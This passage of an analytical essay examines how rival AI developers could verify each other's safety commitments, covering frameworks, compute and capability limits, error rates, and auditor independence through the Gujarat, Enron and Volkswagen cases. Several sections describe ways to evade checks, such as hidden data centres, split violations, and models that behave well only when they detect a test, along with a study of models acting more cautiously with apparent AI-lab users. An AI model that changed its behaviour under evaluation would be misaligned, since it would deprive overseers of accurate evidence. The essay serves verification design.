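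At the AI summit in Seoul in 2024, companies made further safety commitments, and twelve of them later published safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

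The study scored companies' promises, so even a perfect score would not have shown that a company kept them. The standard was demanding for such new documents, and some companies have since revised theirs. The findings about wording are more useful to a rival. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. If A promises only to consider a pause, it can do so and then carry on without breaking its promise, so B would have no violation to detect.

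### Who can change the rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) makes a firmer pledge. If a model reaches the "critical" tier, OpenAI is to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a critical standard. But OpenAI sets that standard, and it wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached that tier, so B can't know what the rule will be by the time it applies.

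The same version lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards it requires if another developer builds or releases a system with high or critical capability "without instituting comparable safeguards to the ones we have committed to". OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to validate that claim. OpenAI's announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, put this more briefly as "we may adjust our requirements". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line the next day.

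The conditions constrain OpenAI somewhat, since using the clause secretly would break it. But suppose every developer had such a clause and safeguards could be scored out of 10. If all the developers were at 8 and one dropped to 4, each of the others could drop to 5 and still be more protective than the first. The condition about overall risk should limit this, although a company might argue that the careless developer had already caused most of the damage. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time.

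A lack of evidence has opposite effects under the OpenAI and Anthropic policies. OpenAI can't use its competitor clause to relax unless it can confirm that a rival has been careless, while Anthropic's promise to match its rivals doesn't apply if it can't confirm that they are being careful.

Anthropic's promises used to be less conditional. Before February 2026, as Anthropic itself described it, the policy committed the company to keeping the risks from its own models acceptably low, whatever its rivals did. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do in any case from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Of the industry-wide recommendations, it wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called this the policy's most significant update yet, and four more versions followed within five months:

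| Date in 2026 | Version | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 3.0 | Drops the unconditional commitment on risk levels; adds Risk Reports and outside review of them |
| 2 April | 3.1 | Clarifies the threshold for AI that automates research; states that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it |
| 29 April | 3.2 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
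| 26 May | 3.3 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 8 July | 3.4 | Revises the automated research threshold again; reduces the number of staff who must receive unredacted reports |

The April revision strengthened outside review, so not all of these changes loosened the policy. Version 3.4 was still the latest when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

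The automated research threshold shows how much can depend on interpretation. In February Anthropic said it would treat the threshold as crossed when a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In April it explained that this meant overall progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if overall progress were constant or slowing, even if AI tools were making it dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. If AI doubled the speed of research while other obstacles halved it, progress would stay level and the threshold would remain uncrossed, even though AI was responsible for half of the speed. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might well continue without accelerating, and admitted that the threshold had been hard to define. This reasoning is sensible enough, but a rival that had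 relied on a different reading would have had no say.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI needs a competitor's consent to change its policy. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions and can act without the company's internal Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse those decisions. Anthropic promises to publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so B could get no warning after holding back for months because it relied on the old version.

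An earlier episode was harmless but followed the same pattern. Anthropic (2026) records that in October 2024 the company reported completing some evaluations three days after its three-month deadline and conducting others without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged the risk minimal and extended the deadline to six months. Anthropic deserves credit for reporting the delay, but the same company found the breach, decided how serious it was and rewrote the rule.

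People disagree about whether the February rewrite broke a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving an Anthropic employee's personal views, pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. A commenter replied that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* counted a promise not to move ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the commitments that Anthropic had abandoned. The dispute matters little to B, because either the promise was always revocable, as the employee argues, or Anthropic revoked it anyway, as the critics argue.

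### When publishing might be enough

A published specification is still some evidence. In the assurance game, B needed to be 75 percent confident that A would pace. Imagine 100 companies like A, of which B expects 60 to pace and 40 to race. If 95 percent of the pacing companies and 80 percent of the racing companies would publish a safety framework, then 57 pacing companies and 32 racing companies will publish one. Seeing A's framework therefore raises B's confidence from 60 percent to 57/89, or 64 percent, which is still below the 75 percent it needs. But if the framework were so hard to fake that only 40 percent of the racing companies, or 16, would publish one, B's confidence would rise to 57/73, or 78 percent, and B would pace.

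An ordinary pledge is easy to fake, and a racing company has a reason to fake one, because it does better if its rival slows down.

Expensive actions are better evidence than documents. When Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, criticised Anthropic's record in October, Amodei replied by listing choices that had cost the company money, including strict biological safeguards, the delay of a model called Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agreed that the costs were substantial but thought that other considerations had forced several of the choices. To the extent that they did, B can learn less from those choices about what Anthropic will do when it is free to choose.

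Legislation can also make a pledge harder to fake. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they manage risk, including risk from models they use internally. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues noted that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as relying on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The law has already inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

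This is a serious objection to the claim that a specification is only a statement of intent, because under SB 53 a false promise can be an offence, and the company can't cancel the law. But the company still writes the promise, and having to keep it gives the company a reason to promise less. OpenAI now has two documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework too. Calvin complained that it contained no binding provisions on internal deployment, and Amodei defended this as necessary for flexibility. B would therefore have to check which document contains the promise it is relying on.

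The fine is also small. One million dollars is about a millionth of the valuation at which Anthropic reportedly filed to go public, so it would do little to offset the gains from winning a race. Public exposure might hurt a company more, but only if someone discovers the violation. Singer and colleagues wrote that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing models.

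A company's own staff are the most likely to discover a violation. OpenAI and Anthropic both let employees report suspected breaches of their frameworks, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Written rules help because an engineer can compare what the company is doing with what it said it would do.

Suppose 200 people know about a violation, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of telling an outsider in any given month. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percent a month. In the repeated game, that is enough to deter cheating for a modest prize but far below the 59 percent needed when a decisive lead is at stake. If only 20 people know, the monthly chance is about 2 percent, which is too low even for the modest prize. These numbers are guesses, and colleagues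 who share a mission or own stock in the company probably don't decide independently. Internal reports also go to managers and the board, so a rival may never hear of them. Customers can punish a bad product, but they have no way to notice an undeclared training run.

### The race to the top

Amodei's "Race to the Top" relies on imitation. Besides competition for recruits, Amodei expects companies to adopt safety techniques that others publish, and he expects detailed public risk analyses to improve society's oversight of the industry. If he is right, companies may converge on good practice without proof of each other's conduct, because each has its own reasons to improve.

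A leading company has more influence over the others, but staying in the lead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers this a bad trade-off, because rivals copy the race for more powerful AI along with the safety practices, and he thinks even the best current practices are woefully inadequate. He also worries that job applicants may praise a practice just to seem a good cultural fit, which would give other companies a false impression of its importance.

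Imitation is also limited because recruits and customers can reward only what they can see. They can see that a company publishes Risk Reports, but not that it decided against a secret training run, so imitation should work better for reporting than for restraint. It may work well for verification, since outsiders can see a company invite evaluators into its building, and Altman quickly matched Amodei's offer to do so.

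### What a specification contributes

B can check whether A has broken a rule only if the rule is written down. Once A has published its promise not to train a larger model until the current one passes test X, an evaluator knows which test to repeat and an engineer at A knows what would count as a breach. Publication also dates the promise. Anthropic keeps its old versions and a log of changes, so anyone can see that it redefined its automated research threshold twice between February and July.

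How much B gains depends on the wording. "Larger" might refer to the compute used in training or to the model's abilities, and a pass might mean one success in fifty attempts. Wang and colleagues recommended that a commitment specify both its goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. In its competitor clause, OpenAI promises to share information validating its claim that its safeguards are still stronger than the other developer's, but the clause doesn't specify what information it would share or with whom.

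## Which claims would have to be checked

An inspector couldn't check A's promise about test X without first asking both companies what it meant. To make the promise verifiable, A and B have to turn it into a claim with a measure, a threshold and an agreed form of evidence. For example, "We won't train a larger model yet" might become "between January and June we used no more than 10²⁶ operations to train any one model", with records from all of A's chips as the evidence. An operation is a single addition or multiplication.

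Companies can rewrite many rules in this way. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) express a range of rules as measurable properties of models, data and code. For example, if the rule is to halt work on a dangerous model, a new, better model whose training history leads back to it would indicate a breach. But they warn that a technical rule may not capture the goal behind it. B cares about A's operations only because more operations tend to produce a more capable model. If A learns to get the same model from fewer operations, its claim can stay true while the promise loses its value to B.

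### Six claims, from easier to harder

| A's claim | What would be a breach | Innocent conduct that could look like one |
|---|---|---|
| Customers are using the model that passed test X | A serves a different model, or the same one without its safeguards | A moves the model to new chips, which give slightly different answers |
| A training run used no more than 10²⁵ operations | The run used more | The chips repeated some calculations to save memory |
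| Certain chips only run models and don't train them | A trains a model on them | A has its models answer millions of test questions overnight |
| Training followed the declared code and data | A added prohibited data | Engineers fixed a bug or restarted a run after a crash |
| The model passed its safety tests without adapting to being tested | The model behaves well only when it detects a test | The model remarks that a question looks like a test, but would have given the same answer anyway |
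| A's overall progress stayed within an agreed limit | A advanced faster than agreed | The measurement was wrong, or a new test happened to suit A's models |

Company A could use receipts to show which model it is serving. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that chips produce receipts for the work they do when answering users. A verifier could then match those receipts to the model that passed the test. The companies would have to agree how exact the match should be, because the same model can give slightly different results on different hardware.

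The operation count for a training run depends on whether repeated calculations are included, because chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a company declares a run of 10²⁵ operations while its chips actually perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. A and B could avoid a dispute over the difference by agreeing beforehand whether repeated operations count. If they instead tolerated a 50 percent excess, A could use the allowance to train for 50 percent longer.

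The claim that chips only run models is hard to define. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model produces many answers, a program or another model scores them, and the company adjusts the model towards the better ones. Producing those answers is much the same work as serving customers, so chips that never adjust a model can still do a large part of the work of training one. A and B need to decide whether that is a breach.

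A verifier would probably have to check the declared code and data by sampling, which can miss small violations. Baker and colleagues note that their methods could verify compliance with a rule about 90 percent of a model's training data but not necessarily with a rule about all of it, because using a small amount of prohibited data takes little compute. This weakness matters if, for example, a modest collection of biological sequences is enough to make a model dangerous.

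A may not know whether its claim about the safety tests is true. A would be cheating if it deliberately trained the model to recognise tests, but the model could also pick up that ability during ordinary training. A could then make a false claim in good faith, and even complete training records might not reveal that it was false, because B wants to know what the model would do when it was sure nobody was testing it. This problem will probably get worse. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a prediction by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki that models will become still more aware of evaluation and training.

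### Correctness and completeness

A's declaration is correct if A did what it describes, and complete if it leaves nothing out. Baker and colleagues divide the checking into four tasks. The verifier has to establish that the declared activity happened as described and that it followed the rules. It also has to rule out secret work in the data centres it knows about and the existence of secret data centres.

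Suppose A declares three training runs. The verifier can examine all three, and an honest A can help by supplying evidence about each. But A has no evidence to supply about a fourth run that never took place. It can only account for enough of its chips' other work to show that too little computing capacity was left for a fourth run. This is called compute accounting. It is more intrusive than checking the declared runs, because A has to open up work unrelated to the promise, including work for its customers.

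Small errors matter a lot in this accounting. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about 10²⁶ operations a month. If the verifier's accounts are accurate to within 10 percent, A could hide 10²⁵ operations a month, or 10²⁶ in ten months.

Accounting for known chips will not reveal unknown ones. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to show that no undeclared work ran on a given cluster of chips, but it puts undeclared clusters fully outside its scope. A company that wants to cheat will choose the method least likely to expose it. Suppose the verifier has a 90 percent chance each month of catching a false declaration, a 90 percent chance of catching secret work in a known data centre, and a 20 percent chance of finding a hidden data centre. A will build the hidden data centre,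 and the verifier's chance of catching it will be only 20 percent a month, far below the 59 percent that the monthly model required for a decisive lead.

A could also split a violation, running half of it in a hidden data centre and half in a known one, so that neither half reaches the limit. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the limit for each check at perhaps half the overall limit.

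### Why compute is a weak proxy for progress

A pace limit needs a measure of progress, and the most obvious one is training compute. Caputo (2025) observed in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assumed that companies would make models more capable by scaling up pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation when it supported California's SB 53.

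On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimated the figure and that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms. Kaplan (2026) likewise wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. A company could therefore have kept a promise to stay below 10²⁶ operations all year and still released models that advanced the frontier.

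Lowering the threshold helps for a while. McCandlish said that relying on 10²⁶ operations alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the scope of regulation, and that since June Anthropic had recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do. But if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁵ in just over two years, and would then fall below the lower threshold too.

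Training that needs less compute also makes hidden data centres more dangerous. In the earlier example, 10,000 chips could perform 10²⁶ operations in ten months, and A might hide 10,000 chips more easily than 100,000. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) wrote that Anthropic's figure included reinforcement learning, and called the figure really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, since unmonitored chips might soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that the disclosure covered most, but not all, of the year's Claude models, and that the most capable ones might well have used more compute.

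Compute is still useful to a verifier, because chips are physical objects that it can count, and Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Counting chips can help show whether A had enough spare compute for an undeclared run, but compute is a poor guide to how capable the resulting model would be.

### Measuring capability instead

Two weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a measure that accounts for better pretraining algorithms. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.9 means that the model gives the correct next piece of text a geometric average probability of about 41 percent, and a loss of 0.7 means about 50 percent. Pachocki expected further transformative capabilities at around 0.68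 to 0.7. He suggested that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to them and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Unlike a count of operations, these losses would have shown B that something had changed.

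Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and describing three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The most serious is that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the largest gains. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces figures that Kaplan gave for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's index of overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
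|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observed that loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

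The other drawbacks are that companies could shift their loss figures by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation, and that a limit on loss would push them towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of manipulation. A model that never produces the letter Z has infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any text containing one, but it could still be extremely capable. A competent auditor would spot that trick, but would find it much harder to decide whether a company that had switched to a different training objective, such as predicting several pieces of text at once, was gaming the measure or just doing research.

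Companies' figures can also differ when both are honest. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a sentence equally well, each with a total loss of 12. If one model splits the sentence into 12 tokens and the other into 16, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.75. Each company also tests its models on its own code, so B can compare the slopes of the two curves but not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset to solve this.

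They worry more that companies would keep discovering better algorithms without using them, so anyone who broke the limit or stole the discoveries could catch up very quickly. In terms of the monthly model, the gain from cheating would grow the longer the agreement lasted. They still support the proposal, preferably with a limit on algorithmic progress as well.

A capability index measures the finished model, including what it learned from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score, giving more weight to questions that better separate strong models from weak ones. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. But Epoch's 90 percent uncertainty range for a single model is typically 3 to 7 points wide.

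That is a problem for anyone enforcing a speed limit. Suppose A agrees to halve its pace to 7 points a year but secretly continues at 14. After three months it will have gained 3.5 points instead of 1.75. If each score is accurate to within 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is accurate only to within about 2.8, so the excess of 1.75 could easily be noise. The excess would reach 2.8 after about five months. Comparing scores would therefore probably expose a company that ignores the agreement for a year, but not one that wants a lead of a few weeks.

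Two honest verifiers could also disagree about whether A had sped up if they used different tests. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four measures showed progress speeding up, and all three concentrated on programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers. The fourth, which gave models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's index is a version of Epoch's that relies mostly on Anthropic's own private tests, so B couldn't reproduce the scores even if it had the models.

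B also cannot measure a model it has never seen. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that the November model scored well above the best released one. A pace limit based on released models would not have covered any of the three.

Kaplan proposed using several measures together, covering overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company allocates its compute. These measures can mislead, because a company could automate a lot of routine work without advancing any faster, or reclassify an experiment as safety research. Measuring acceleration directly requires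 sensitive information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

Using several measures would make it harder for A to cheat on all of them at once, but it would also give an honest A more chances to fail one. If three independent measures each wrongly flag 5 percent of honest periods, about 14 percent of honest periods will fail at least one measure.

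### How much an alarm proves

Suppose a verifier inspects 1,000 periods, such as company-months, and 5 percent of them contain a breach. The inspection catches 90 percent of breaches and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean periods.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Breach** | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| **No breach** | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |
| **Total** | 92.5 | 907.5 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 92.5 alarms, or about 49 percent, are correct. Although the check sounds at least 90 percent reliable, slightly more than half of its alarms are false because clean periods far outnumber breaches. That share grows as companies commit fewer breaches. If only 1 percent of periods contained a breach, about 15 percent of alarms would be correct.

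The same check is much better at reassuring B. When there is no alarm, the chance that A complied rises from 95 percent to more than 99 percent, at least for the kind of breach it can detect.

Automatic penalties would therefore punish innocent companies about as often as guilty ones. If a single alarm triggered the permanent race in the monthly model, two honest companies would have nearly a 10 percent chance each month of ending their agreement, which would last about ten months on average. With five honest companies, it would last between four and five months. Companies that expected the agreement to end so soon would have less future cooperation to lose, and so less reason to comply.

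A second check helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Applying one with the same accuracy to the 92.5 flagged periods would confirm 40.5 real breaches and only about 2.4 false ones, so a confirmed alarm would be right about 94 percent of the time. Requiring both checks to agree would also lower the share of breaches caught from 90 percent to 81 percent. But if the first check raised a false alarm because A's chips repeated calculations to save memory, counting their operations again would produce the same wrong answer. The verifier would need a different kind of evidence, such as the training code.

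Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to ambiguous findings in steps. It would first ask for clarification, then carry out a focused investigation, then make more intrusive checks, and finally pause the chips concerned temporarily or impose a partial penalty. Each step gives an honest company a chance to clear itself, but the process also allows more time for training if the company is dishonest.

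## Why rivals must trust the checker, and what other industries show

Each of those steps requires company A to open more of its business to a verifier, and company B to accept what the verifier reports. The two companies will worry about different things.

A has to believe the verifier won't leak A's secrets or misjudge A. An inspector who has read A's training code could later take a job at B and bring A's methods. An inspector who doesn't understand the code could mistake a restarted run for an undeclared one.

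B has to believe that the verifier is competent, saw enough, and would report bad news. Suppose B is 60 percent confident that A is pacing, and the verifier would notice a breach 90 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the verifier always reports what it notices, a clean report raises B's confidence to 94 percent, above the 75 percent B needs in the assurance game. If the verifier would keep quiet about half of the breaches it noticed, a clean report raises B's confidence to only 73 percent, so B races.

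These worries conflict. If A fears leaks, it will show the verifier less, which gives B less reason to believe a clean report.

### The parts of independence

Whether a verifier will report bad news depends largely on its independence, which has at least five parts:

- Who chooses the verifier? If A does, it can pick a lenient one, and verifiers who want work have a reason to become known for leniency.
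- Who pays? A verifier that depends on A's fees risks losing them if it reports a breach.
- Who can dismiss it? A could accept a strict verifier and then get rid of it after the first unwelcome finding.
- Who controls publication? B learns nothing from a finding that A can keep out of the report.
- Where do its staff work next? An inspector who hopes for a job at A may go easy on it, and one who is about to join B is a danger to A's secrets.

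A verifier can be independent in some of these ways and not in others. A government inspector whose salary doesn't depend on A may still hope to work there. An independent verifier also isn't necessarily competent. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert to match every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role.

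### Polluting factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these arrangements matter comes from a randomised trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution in the plant's air and waste water, and sent a report to the state regulator.

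The system had formal safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

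Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the arrangement for about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked those plants at random and left the others under the old rules for comparison (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

| | Old rules (240 plants) | New rules (233 plants) |
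|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Who checked the auditor | Hardly anyone | Engineering colleges, which repeated a random 20 percent of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the more accurate half of auditors, 40,000 for the next quarter and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

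The repeated readings, or back-checks, covered the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. Auditors knew that back-checks could happen but not when. The colleges were not allowed to audit these plants, so they weren't competing for the work. Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare reports with actual pollution in both groups.

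Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for suspended particles, a form of air pollution. The back-checks found that 59 percent exceeded it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have been inventing readings low enough to pass but not so low that they looked suspicious.

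Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that share by about 80 percent. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation, the study's figures imply that a report of compliance was correct about 66 percent of the time under the old rules and about 92 percent under the new ones. Some false reporting continued, since the auditors' particle readings still clustered below the limit more than the back-check readings did.

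Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The new rules therefore didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. For B, an evaluator's good reputation is a poor substitute for knowing the terms on which A hired it.

Pollution was also lower at plants under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audit visits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent. The worst polluters accounted for almost all of it, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. This is probably because accurate reports exposed the worst polluters to the regulator's harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a reading was less than one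 and a half times the limit, but in more than 70 percent when it was over ten times the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show which one mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, although the researchers had not randomised its timing. They think the parts depend on each other. An auditor could take the higher fee and carry on as before if there were no back-checks, and one known for leniency would still get work if auditors weren't assigned at random. The trial lasted only two years, and the researchers warned that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

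Measuring smoke is much easier than judging an AI company's safety, and Gujarat had many more plants to audit than there are frontier developers. If an auditor files false reports on 15 plants and each report has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one is back-checked is 96 percent. For an AI evaluator who files two false reports a year, that chance would be only 36 percent, so back-checks on AI evaluators would have to be much more frequent.

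Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials can choose who audits a plant. The state's new guidelines also require someone to double-check auditors' work (J-PAL, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*). India's national rules, which date from August 2025 (Law and Other Things, *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*), are less strict. They provide for random assignment (Policy Circle, *Environment Audit Rules 2025*), but companies can also hire auditors themselves to check their own compliance (Mongabay India, *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities*, 2025). If an AI rule let A commission its own friendly audit alongside the official one, it would need to make clear to B which audit was official.

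### Enron and its auditor

Reputation should matter more to a famous accounting firm than to a small environmental auditor. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest US accounting firms, approved the energy company Enron's accounts for years. In late 2001 Enron admitted overstating its past profits by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt within weeks.

Enron chose Andersen as its auditor and paid it $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for other work. In February 2001, Andersen's staff discussed whether to drop Enron. They knew that Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, was also earning money from a partnership that did business with the company. Fox News (2015) reported that they expected Enron's fees to reach perhaps $100 million a year, judged that they could manage the risks, and kept Enron as a client.

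Andersen's chief executive, Joseph Berardino, denied that the money had made the firm less vigilant, CFO magazine reported. Motives are hard to prove, but Enron also influenced who checked its books. Carl Bass, an accounting specialist at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's methods, and Andersen took him off the Enron work in March 2001 after Enron complained. Staff also moved between the firms. Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, had worked for Andersen.

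Andersen's failure eventually ruined it. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice after its staff destroyed Enron documents, and in 2002 it surrendered its accounting licences. The Supreme Court later overturned the verdict, but the damage to its reputation prevented a comeback, according to The Washington Times' *Arthur Andersen*. The danger of ruin had not kept its audits honest, perhaps because the fees arrived every year while ruin was only a remote possibility.

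Congressional inquiries found poor self-governance by the auditing profession and poor oversight by Enron's board, according to the Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal*. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to check the auditors. The board decides which firms may audit public companies, inspects their work, and can fine them. The act also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, restricted the other services auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and made auditors wait a year before taking certain senior finance jobs at those companies.

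A company still chooses and pays its own auditor, though its managers have less control over the choice. Duflo and colleagues recount that three former heads of the US securities regulator wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors found that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose many of those audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Still, without the board, investors would have had little way to learn of the problem.

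### Volkswagen and conduct that changes under test

A verifier with no reason to be lenient can still miss violations if it sees too little. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised an official emissions test from clues such as steering wheel position, speed, and how long the engine had been running. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

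Regulators tested cars with a laboratory procedure that Volkswagen knew in advance, and for years its cars passed. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem by fitting portable instruments to three diesel cars and driving them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, while a BMW generally stayed within it. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, had commissioned the study without suspecting fraud.

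The researchers published their road-test results, which exposed the discrepancy, in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and offered a recall, but California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that the repair did little to reduce emissions. Volkswagen admitted the deception only in September 2015, after US and California regulators forced it to explain the discrepancy by refusing to approve its 2016 models until it did. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

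An AI model might change its behaviour in a similar way without anyone designing it to. In an August 2026 study described by Krywko, the nonprofit AI lab Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who they appeared to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI lab. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer did.

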